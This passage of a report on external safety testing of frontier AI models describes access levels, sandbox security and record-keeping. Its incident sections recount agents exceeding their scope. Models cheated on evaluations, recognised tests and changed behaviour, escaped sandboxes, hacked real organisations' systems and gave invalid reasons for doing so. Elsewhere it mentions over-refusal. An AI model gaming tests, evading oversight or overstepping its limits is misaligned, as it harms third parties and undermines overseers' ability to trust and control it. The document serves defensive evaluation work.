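An API lets the tester name the exact model and send it thousands of prompts automatically. This makes it the natural choice for measurements that need many repetitions, but it requires some technical skill and leaves out much of the finished product. Companies also build their own services on the API, so if harmful requests arrive from a company's account, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether the company or one of its customers sent them. ChatGPT doesn't have this problem, so safeguards that work there need separate testing in the API.

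A feedback platform is a website built for testers, where they can compare several answers side by side and respond to set questions about them. OpenAI used this format when security professionals compared GPT-5 with o3 on attack planning. Experts need no programming skill to use such a platform, and their judgements arrive in a consistent form. But the layout affects what they find. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a screen resembling ChatGPT encourages exploration, while one designed for labelling data steers testers into specific tasks.

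In a restricted research environment, testers work with sensitive versions or documents on computers that the developer controls, sometimes on its premises, and can't take the material away. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, use a secure on-site environment. Such an environment can allow much deeper access than the other interfaces, but someone has to build it, supervise it and check what leaves it.

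For GPT-5, OpenAI ran early research on an internal platform, tested some safeguards through the API, and tested others inside ChatGPT.

### Testing where no user is present

Testing on a separate system protects bystanders. If a tester puts a hostile instruction on a public web page to see whether a browsing agent will follow it, other people's agents may read it too. Using a closed copy of the product and a private web page removes that danger, provided the test stays contained.

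A separate system also lets the two sides agree on who keeps the logs. OpenAI gave GPT-5's assessors "zero-data retention" where they needed it, so it did not store their exchanges with the model. This protects organisations with private test questions, which lose much of their value if they end up in a model's training data. But the developer can't look up a disputed result later, so the testers have to keep full records themselves.

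Testers with designated accounts can also avoid accidental bans like those in the ChatGPT Agent campaign. The developer can also reduce the safeguards, which it could not responsibly do on a service with real customers. Without such an arrangement, outsiders face both the safeguards and the service's usage limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that safeguards can hide a model's true abilities and that usage limits can leave testers with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion.

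Testing a model in a different setup from the one users have may produce results that don't apply to the product they use. Even small settings can matter. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 for dangerous abilities with its "verbosity", which controls how much the model writes, set higher than API customers could select. It cautioned that scores can change with this setting.

The harness and the budget can matter much more. When AISI raised the budget for a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent, because a stripped-down interface can make a model look weaker than it is when customers use it.

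A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in an evaluation and changed its approach to suit the type of evaluation. An artificial environment plausibly makes this more likely. Results obtained with lowered safeguards don't show how the model behaves for the public, as OpenAI pointed out in August 2026.

When a developer argues that a model may be dangerous but that its safeguards make it fit for release, it needs tests with the safeguards off to assess the danger and tests with them on to assess the safeguards. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-5, which it treated, as a precaution, as highly capable in biology.

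Early access to a system can also help testers attack it later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed the released product, according to OpenAI's update on its work with the American and British institutes.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, testers can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't see its internal calculations. Black-box access can still include much more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a helpful-only model and the ability to switch off its filters.

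Grey-box access gives testers partial knowledge of how the model and its safeguards work. They might see how a filter scored each message, retrain the model on their own data, or read the probability the model assigned to each possible next token.

Those probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose that a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. A tester who asks the question 100 times has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of never seeing it happen. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 attempts:

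n = p(1 − p) / SE² = (0.01 × 0.99) / 0.001² = 9,900

If the model answers immediately with a single letter, a tester who can see the probabilities can read off the 1% after one attempt. For a longer answer, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the chance of only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer could have many wordings. A model that reasons before it answers may also reach different conclusions on different attempts, so the tester still has to repeat the question.

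White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internals. They can read and alter its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. They can also use gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and retrain the model towards any goal they choose. This may expose abilities or hidden behaviour that no practical number of prompts would reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite research on openly available models in which white-box methods found harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed commercial model.

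Reasoning traces are the working notes that many current models write before they answer. They help a tester tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing to. Charnock and colleagues class them as black-box access because they are model output, but developers often withhold them from customers.

METR had another AI model review GPT-5's traces from 789 runs for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test, and found no clear evidence of it. The review did detect many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). People who read the traces also noticed that in one run GPT-5 had correctly identified the test it was taking.

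Traces can reveal reasons to doubt a reassuring result. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by letting it know that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a comparison condition. It may therefore have answered honestly partly because it suspected a test, which Apollo could not have seen from the answers.

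All of this assumes that traces reflect how the model reached its answer. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. METR could not independently confirm this from the model's answers, so its reading of the traces relied partly on OpenAI's assurance.

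### The January 2026 access taxonomy

To give developers and testers a shared way to describe access, Charnock and colleagues separate it into three dimensions: model access, information about the model, and time. The information can cover training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. They then combine the dimensions into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

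| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, reasoning traces and the option to switch filters off | Standing instructions and tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal results, details of safety filters | At least 20 working days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| **AL2** | Grey-box, including retraining on the tester's data, token probabilities and filter responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
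| **AL3** | White-box, including activations, gradients and full access to filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The minimum of 20 working days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Testers have often had much less. For example, Apollo Research and AISI got under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who get one to three weeks will probably find mainly obvious flaws, since they will rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

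The paper's main claim is that deeper access makes testing more rigorous. Testers should miss fewer dangerous abilities, and if they have time to repeat and correct their tests, they should also raise fewer false alarms. The dimensions can partly compensate for one another. For instance, token probabilities help a tester who has little time because they reduce the number of attempts needed. But the paper warns against treating one dimension as a replacement for another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal hidden behaviour that white-box methods could find, and a tester with only three days can make little use of a large file of documents.

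They also claim that better access increases trust, because outsiders can check the developer's statements. Long-term access to an unchanged version would let other testers replicate a result and make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure whether governments or the public trust such results more.

The paper accepts that deeper access creates real risks. A tester could use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, misuse a helpful-only version, or carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. The paper argues that leaks are unlikely and that developers can probably control the risk through confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, audit logs and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors under comparable rules. The paper concludes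 that AL2 is "clearly within reach". Its argument rests largely on such comparisons rather than on data about how often AI testers have leaked anything, and a stolen frontier model could do harm that a leaked bank document could not.

The access levels are also less clear-cut than their names suggest. The authors describe AL1 as giving "minimal information", yet it includes the design and performance of safety filters, information they elsewhere class as "substantial". They also relied on public accounts of what developers provide, so they may have misjudged current practice. A test report should list what the testers received, even if it also gives an access level.

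### What GPT-5's assessors received

OpenAI's default is to give assessors models that are ready for the public, with deeper access if a critical safety question requires it. For GPT-5 it provided early versions and a selection of its own test results. Organisations testing biology and hacking could use the model both with and without safeguards, and several assessors could read its reasoning traces. The terms varied:

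- METR had three weeks, reasoning traces for some of its tests, and all the key background information it requested.
- Apollo Research could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI limited how fast it could do so.
- SecureBio tested standard and helpful-only versions through the API.
- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking the safeguards through the API.
- AISI received prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, OpenAI's rules on biological content, and the reasoning traces of the models that did the monitoring.

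METR had black-box access to the model under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, and its three weeks fell short of 20 working days. AISI's access was closer to grey-box, because OpenAI gave it detailed knowledge of the safeguards so that it could find weaknesses more easily than an attacker could. This makes the test demanding, but the result doesn't show how long an uninformed attacker would need.

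METR needed background information from OpenAI because three weeks of questions could not reveal how OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", stating, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR said that this gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also pointed out that some dangers, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company, begin before outside testing starts. If METR had found a serious risk of that kind, the best time to act would already have passed.

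METR's access had improved by June 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still could not get a robust measurement. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the task length it could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to over 270 hours, if it counted as success. METR added that no traditional pre-release test could establish whether future models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Establishing this would take deep access to internal systems, which is the argument for embedded assessors.

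### Why gpt-oss received a review of methods

Safeguards around a model offer little protection once anyone can download it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker could retrain it to stop refusing. The relevant version to test was therefore the most dangerous model an attacker could make from gpt-oss, and that model did not yet exist.

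OpenAI built its own approximation by training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests and then to perform better in biology and hacking. The company concluded that neither retrained version reached its "High" threshold for dangerous ability. Few outsiders could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked for a review of it instead.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang carried out the review. They saw a draft paper, details of the training data and the methods, and results from an earlier experiment on another model, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

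METR (2025) asked for closer checks of a test on correcting laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The review led OpenAI to rerun every model on a corrected version of the test, after an earlier version turned out to overstate models' performance. In response to the review, OpenAI also added training data more relevant to the task.

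But the scope was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR also did not have to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not disclose the scores that would have put the model in the "High" category. Without those scores, reviewers could judge the experiment's design but could not check its conclusion against a stated limit.

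OpenAI's reason for choosing a review is convincing for the retraining but less so for the tests that followed, because outsiders without the equipment to retrain a model can still test one that the developer has retrained for them. SecureBio ran its own tests on a retrained version and found it generally stronger than the open model DeepSeek R1 in its ordinary form but less reliable than o3. For future open-weight releases, developers could have outsiders both review how they made the worst-case version and independently test what it can do.

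### Matching the set-up to the question

The table gives a reasonable starting point for three common test questions. Planners should go beyond it when the stakes are high or the first results are ambiguous.

| Test question | Model version | Interface | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What can the model do?** | A near-final helpful-only version and the standard version; for an open-weight model, also a version retrained to be dangerous | API with a strong harness, inside a restricted environment if the abilities could cause serious harm | Black-box with reasoning traces as a minimum; grey-box if attackers could retrain the model; white-box if testers suspect hidden abilities |
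| **Do the safeguards hold?** | The release candidate with all safeguards, plus versions with some removed to test each layer | API and product separately, with normal account enforcement for part of the test | Grey-box for a team that looks for weaknesses efficiently; black-box for a team that imitates an ordinary attacker |
| **What will users meet?** | The final version before release, then the released version again after launch and after major updates | The public product, with ordinary settings and accounts | Black-box, with no more information than a customer has |

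## Keeping the test environment secure

Deeper access and weaker safeguards make a test more informative, but they also make losing control of it more dangerous. People might steal or accidentally leak the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outputs from an unreleased version, or a hazardous answer that a tester got from it. The model can also act outside its bounds and affect people outside the test.

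A control against one of these threats may not protect against the other. A hardware key on a tester's account keeps out a thief, but it doesn't restrict an agent already running in the test environment. Cutting the internet connection contains the agent but doesn't stop a tester from photographing the screen.

Published advice mostly covers either threats from people or threats from the models themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, covers theft, misuse and accidents by people, and largely leaves aside models that misbehave on their own. In autumn 2026, American and Australian security agencies published advice on containing AI agents, after agents had acted outside the limits of several tests that summer.

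### Stopping leaks by people

Most outside testers work through an interface that leaves the model's weights on the developer's servers. When testers do hold the weights, a leak is permanent. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. For testers who need the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend protected hardware and environments that block data exports.

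Most testers are more likely to lose a password or a transcript. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing test data and results as high, although they consider access to such material less dangerous overall than most other kinds of access. They describe their ratings as indicative and base them on published research, reported incidents and expert consultation. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

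Before granting access, the developer should check the identity of each person who will use it, not just which organisation employs them, and assess that organisation's security. Each tester then needs a separate login that works only for this test and allows only what the task requires. If a team shares one login, nobody can tell who did what, and cancelling that login locks everyone out.

In August 2025, thieves took login tokens that belonged to a chatbot from the firm Salesloft and used them to extract large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. Testers' credentials could be stolen too, so Hurel and colleagues want them to expire automatically and want someone to check for dormant accounts when a test ends.

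The agent under test also needs its own credentials, so that it never works through a staff member's account. It may learn more about its testers than they expect. In April 2026 AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had run in isolation on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

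Session logs help a developer notice suspicious use, such as a tester collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model. But complete logs also contain every hazardous answer the model gave, which makes them worth stealing. Deleting them quickly reduces this risk, and some assessors ask the developer to keep no logs.

Deleting test records quickly can destroy evidence of incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of the records of 141,006 test runs, which found incidents dating back to April. If the company had deleted its records after 60 days, it would have lost the earliest evidence. A reasonable compromise is for one agreed party to keep encrypted transcripts until a fixed date and let only a few named people read them. Records of network connections contain much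 less hazardous material, so that party can keep them longer.

Testers also need to know how to handle a hazardous answer. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require testers to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use abilities within a set number of hours. Until they do, testers should keep the answer in the test environment and out of email and chat.

### Containing the model under test

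AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. When a model runs code or uses a tool, the action takes place in the sandbox rather than on the tester's ordinary computers. A sandbox can separate the model from the tester's own systems, other test runs and the internet, but it may isolate the model well from one of these and badly from another.

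The test environment should be isolated from the internet by default, and the network should enforce this. Someone also has to test the isolation by trying to connect to the internet from every machine the agent can use. Even correct isolation can fail, as it did in the incident that affected Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

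Live monitoring lets staff stop a run before it does damage. Testers commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning, but this may be getting less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Testers should also watch network traffic, because a connection to an outside address is visible whatever the model writes about it.

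A written scope sets out for both staff and the agent which systems the agent may access and how it may use the internet. Anthropic thinks a clearer prompt would probably have prevented its incidents, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

Experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) support that warning. In a simulation of AISI's July test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. Other developers' models produced similar results. A written rule takes almost no effort to add and makes a breach easy to recognise, but it can't replace a barrier.

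Stop conditions define in advance which events end a run. Sensible triggers include an unexpected outside connection and the loss of the monitoring feed. The person on duty should be able to stop the test without asking permission. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can cancel quickly.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten practices to follow before and after a shutdown. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting. Three others cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public, which is much easier if the tester has the right contacts before an incident. The practices are voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes them as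 the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

The agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. Because the definition includes implicit rules, a tester can't dismiss an incident just because nobody had written the rule down.

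### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI used seven models to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. Two of the models acted outside the test. AISI describes the test as a single challenge in one place, but its fuller account mentions two ranges, and the technical report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) also refers to two challenges.

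| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures work out to about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that another agent had left online.

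AISI had deliberately left the developers' cyber filters off and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. The instructions contained no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules.

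In some runs, an error in the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded the scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

The test began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The agents could have been acting outside the test for up to three days before anyone noticed. Staff began to review the activity within minutes, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before both organisations published their accounts.

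AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside the test. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. The public had no equivalent protection because AISI had left the agents' access to the outside world open.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, the security firm whose tests were accidentally connected to the internet, runs hacking exercises for several developers. The models in these tests were told that they had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. This suggests that neither had checked what the other had set up.

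Irregular normally checks that a fictional target doesn't share its name with a real website. It blamed "human oversight" for missing the match in this case, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Either the shared name or the internet connection alone would have done little damage here, because the models could not have reached the real site without a connection and would have found nothing at the address if the name had been unused.

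Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. It began its own review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs and three real organisations. It notified Irregular and tried to reach all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about a similar case with OpenAI's models. (CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* gives this as the date of the incident itself, but OpenAI gives it as the date of the notification.)

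The consequences were worse than in AISI's case. The OpenAI model that broke into a real website also found and used the site's login details, though Irregular identified no effect beyond the site's data. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model obtained a company's credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. In another, malicious software ran on 15 real systems.

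Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A person reading a sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six, so only automated monitoring could have been expected to catch them.

### A deliberate setting and an error

| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| **Why the internet was reachable** | Staff allowed it on purpose | A misconfiguration that neither Irregular nor the developers knew about |
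| **What the agents' instructions covered** | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet | A false statement that there was no internet access |
| **Missing controls** | Limits on outside connections, live monitoring built for the test, explicit internet rules | A check of every connection before the test, a reliable check of fictional names, live monitoring |
| **Time to detection** | Up to three days | Around three months for Anthropic's earliest incident |
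| **Consequence** | Failed attacks on real people and organisations | Break-ins at real organisations, with access to credentials and data |

The two causes need different remedies. Checking Irregular's connections before the test should have revealed the error, but the same check at AISI would have shown the network working as planned. Earlier in July, AISI had published an exercise in which it used frontier models to search its platform for misconfigurations. Such a search is unlikely to flag a setting that staff chose, so somebody has to review the choice itself. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

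The causes also affect how much responsibility falls on the model. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had received false information about their situation. This is persuasive where a real company shared the target's name, but less so for the other two incidents, because the exercises had not named the organisations that the models affected. Anthropic says that the model in one of those two incidents fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

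Both testers lacked live monitoring. Monitoring might not have prevented the first outside connection, but it could have cut the time to detect it from three days, or three months, to minutes.

### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it reported, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could now resume most of its testing:

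- Staff must actively justify internet access, and finer network controls limit where an agent can connect.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that the intended solution works.

AISI calls this a first phase. Later in October, AISI (2026) stated the principle behind the changes, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A tester can't assume that the next model will need less containment, because AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Anthropic had seen some reason for optimism in its own incidents, because the newest of its three models was the only one that stopped after recognising a real target.

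OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These were the right subjects, but OpenAI promised only a review, not particular rules.

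In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new offline environments and how it had used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. If a well-funded developer's barriers had such gaps, a small assessor's probably do too, and few assessors could afford to search for them on the same scale. Developers could help by testing an assessor's environment before sending it a powerful model.

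Irregular said that it had fixed the faults, though CyberScoop found few details of how. Irregular also planned to document its test set-ups and monitor its logs better, share information faster and prepare for agents that act against instructions. It promised a white paper with updated advice on running such tests, and OpenAI said it would take part.

### What isolation costs

Irregular still defends controlled internet access, which it calls "at times critical for realistic evaluations" because real attackers use the internet. An isolated agent can't download a tool or read about a newly discovered weakness, so it may perform worse in the test than it would for a criminal. If a developer relies on the low score and releases the model with weak safeguards, the public is put at risk.

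Open internet access also makes a high score harder to interpret, because it gives an agent more places to look for a shortcut. A few days before its own incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. An agent that leaves the range has also stopped doing the exercise, and OpenAI notes that its model didn't need to take the two unsanctioned actions to complete the task.

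Testers can supply much of what an agent needs without giving it access to the whole internet. They can provide local copies of software and documentation, or allow connections to a short list of approved addresses. They can give fictional companies domain names with an ending reserved for testing, which nobody can register. These substitutes take work to build, go out of date, and won't include everything a resourceful attacker might find online.

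Testers could also measure how much isolation lowers a model's scores by running the same exercise with and without internet access, using an older model that presents less risk, and publishing the difference. AISI's account of its incident doesn't estimate how much internet access improved the models' scores, so the argument for allowing access is plausible but not backed by data. The difference might not be the same for a newer model, but it would still give testers a better estimate than guessing.

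Testers should therefore start by isolating the model, especially if it is among the most capable or has reduced safeguards. They should open a connection only when the test question requires it, limit the connection to what is required, and have someone watch the run. If they test offline, their report should warn that the model might do better with internet access.

### Checklist before a test starts

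A named person should confirm each item, and the test should wait until every applicable item is complete.

- The team has written down how people could take information out of the test and how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- The developer has checked each tester's identity and the testing organisation's security.
- Every tester has a separate login with multifactor authentication, minimal permissions and an expiry date.
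- The agent has its own short-lived credentials and no access to staff accounts.
- Someone has tried to reach the internet, the tester's other systems and other test runs from every machine the agent can use, and the results match the plan.
- If the plan allows internet access, a manager has recorded the reason and the permitted addresses, and has made the decision for this model and not copied it from an earlier one.
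- Someone has checked that no fictional company, website or software package in the exercise shares a name with a real one.
- The written scope and the agent's instructions match, describe the environment truthfully, and include rules for internet use and contact with people.
- A person has confirmed that the intended solution works.
- Live monitoring covers both the agent's actions and its network traffic, and a trial alert has reached the person on duty, including at night or at the weekend if the test will run then.
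- The team has agreed which events end a run, and the person on duty has rehearsed the shutdown and can carry it out without permission.
- The developer and the testers have agreed who keeps the transcripts and network logs, who may read them and when to delete them.
- Testers know where to report a hazardous answer, how quickly, and where not to copy it.
- The contact list includes the developer, the testing organisation, the network host, major online platforms and the relevant government agency, with a deadline in hours for notifying each.
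- The team has agreed who must approve a restart after an incident, and what evidence of containment that person needs.

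## Recording findings and checking that they hold

A screenshot of a chatbot explaining something dangerous may come from an old model or one with its safeguards off, or it may show the only bad answer in a thousand attempts. Unless the testers recorded how they got the answer, the developer can't reproduce the problem or check later whether a fix worked.

### What a usable record contains

OpenAI usually gives its red-teamers a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list its common elements as the prompts and answers, the type of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. They expected this format to need more detail as models began to use tools and hold longer conversations. The playbook for outside evaluators that OpenAI published in May 2026 supplies much of that detail. Together, the two documents suggest a record with these parts:

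- the exact model version, the date, and settings such as the level of reasoning effort
- which safeguards were on, off or reduced
- the whole conversation, including standing instructions, tool use, files and any reasoning traces
- the harness, with its version number
- the number of attempts, including the ones that failed
- the cost in tokens, time and money
- the severity of the finding, on a scale fixed before the test
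- the reason for that severity

Testers should save the exact wording of their instructions, because small differences can change a model's behaviour. METR (2026) believes the prompts in a harness and the phrasing of a task affect how often a model cheats.

Testers can easily leave out failed attempts, but five jailbreaks in ten attempts indicate a much weaker safeguard than five in 5,000. Even a low success rate may sound more reassuring than it should. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt costs $2, the expected cost of one success is $2 / 0.01 = $200, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it.

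Recording the reason for a severity rating lets other people reassess it. If a tester writes only "high", a later reader can't tell whether the model's answer described a rare technique or only sounded alarming. A written reason also helps settle disagreements between experts.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, gives each exchange two marks, one for the request and one for the answer. A single mark would not show whether a malicious request got a harmless answer or an innocent request got a dangerous one.

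Scale's graders score the request from the prompt alone, before they read the answer. Otherwise, the same prompt would look innocent or malicious depending on whether the answer was dangerous. They then score the answer by what the user would still need to do to cause harm. For example, a user who receives working code only needs to find a target, but one who receives an explanation must also write the code.

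The two scores together determine the severity. If a model supplies a working program that scans software for weaknesses, Scale rates the finding medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. This is a sensible way to judge whether the model behaved well, but it is less useful for judging how much an attacker could gain, because an attacker can leave out the victim's name and get the same program. If the record includes both scores, a reader can consider either question.

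Scale's answer score also doesn't measure whether the user could have found the same help elsewhere, which is part of what uplift means. This matters because other models may give that help more readily. In September 2026, Scale put 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. The most permissive, which anyone can download, gave an answer that broke the rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. However, an AI judge decided whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, which doesn't establish that the downloadable model's answers would have worked as well as a frontier model's.

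Graders also need to read whole conversations, since an attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's standard tests have checked only the final answer. In newer tests on mental health, which simulate a difficult user over many turns, OpenAI checks every reply and reports the share that comply with its policy. Checking every reply catches more, but a conversation with 19 safe replies and one dangerous reply would still score 95%. It could also miss three acceptable answers that add up to a working attack tool. Scale would count those answers as the model providing the tool.

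Separate scores also reveal excessive caution. Scale writes four prompts on the same topic, each with a different level of risk, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four also fails. Such refusals are a particular problem in cybersecurity, where most people who ask for help are defenders, students and developers.

### Three claims and the set-up each needs

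OpenAI's playbook sorts the claims that a test can support into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can do this task** | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The harness and budget, and why they fairly represent such a user |
| **The safeguards can withstand this attack** | The strongest credible attack by a defined type of attacker with a defined budget | Which safeguards were on, the general strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |
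| **One model does better than another** | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | The shared conditions, the cost and any known limitations |

A weak test set-up can lead testers to underestimate a model's capabilities. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used "compaction", a way of preserving the important information as a long task continues.

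The budget can have a similar effect. A tenfold increase in budget improved scores on AISI's hacking tests by up to 59%, and the scores were still rising, so even the better result was only a lower limit on what the model could do. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, AISI found in June 2026 that scores in software, mathematics and medicine also depended on the budget.

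Some tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities because the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set such a limit quickly, but the model did too well. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

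When red-teamers test a claim about safeguards, the strength of their attacks has to match that of the attackers the claim covers. A few simple prompts can show only that the safeguards resist simple prompts, while testing with an enormous budget can make a flaw look more likely or more severe than it would be for those attackers.

When comparing models, testing them consistently matters more than getting the best performance from each. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. When it enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models under the new conditions. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the change hadn't distorted them much. METR couldn't retest some of the other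 models because they were no longer available.

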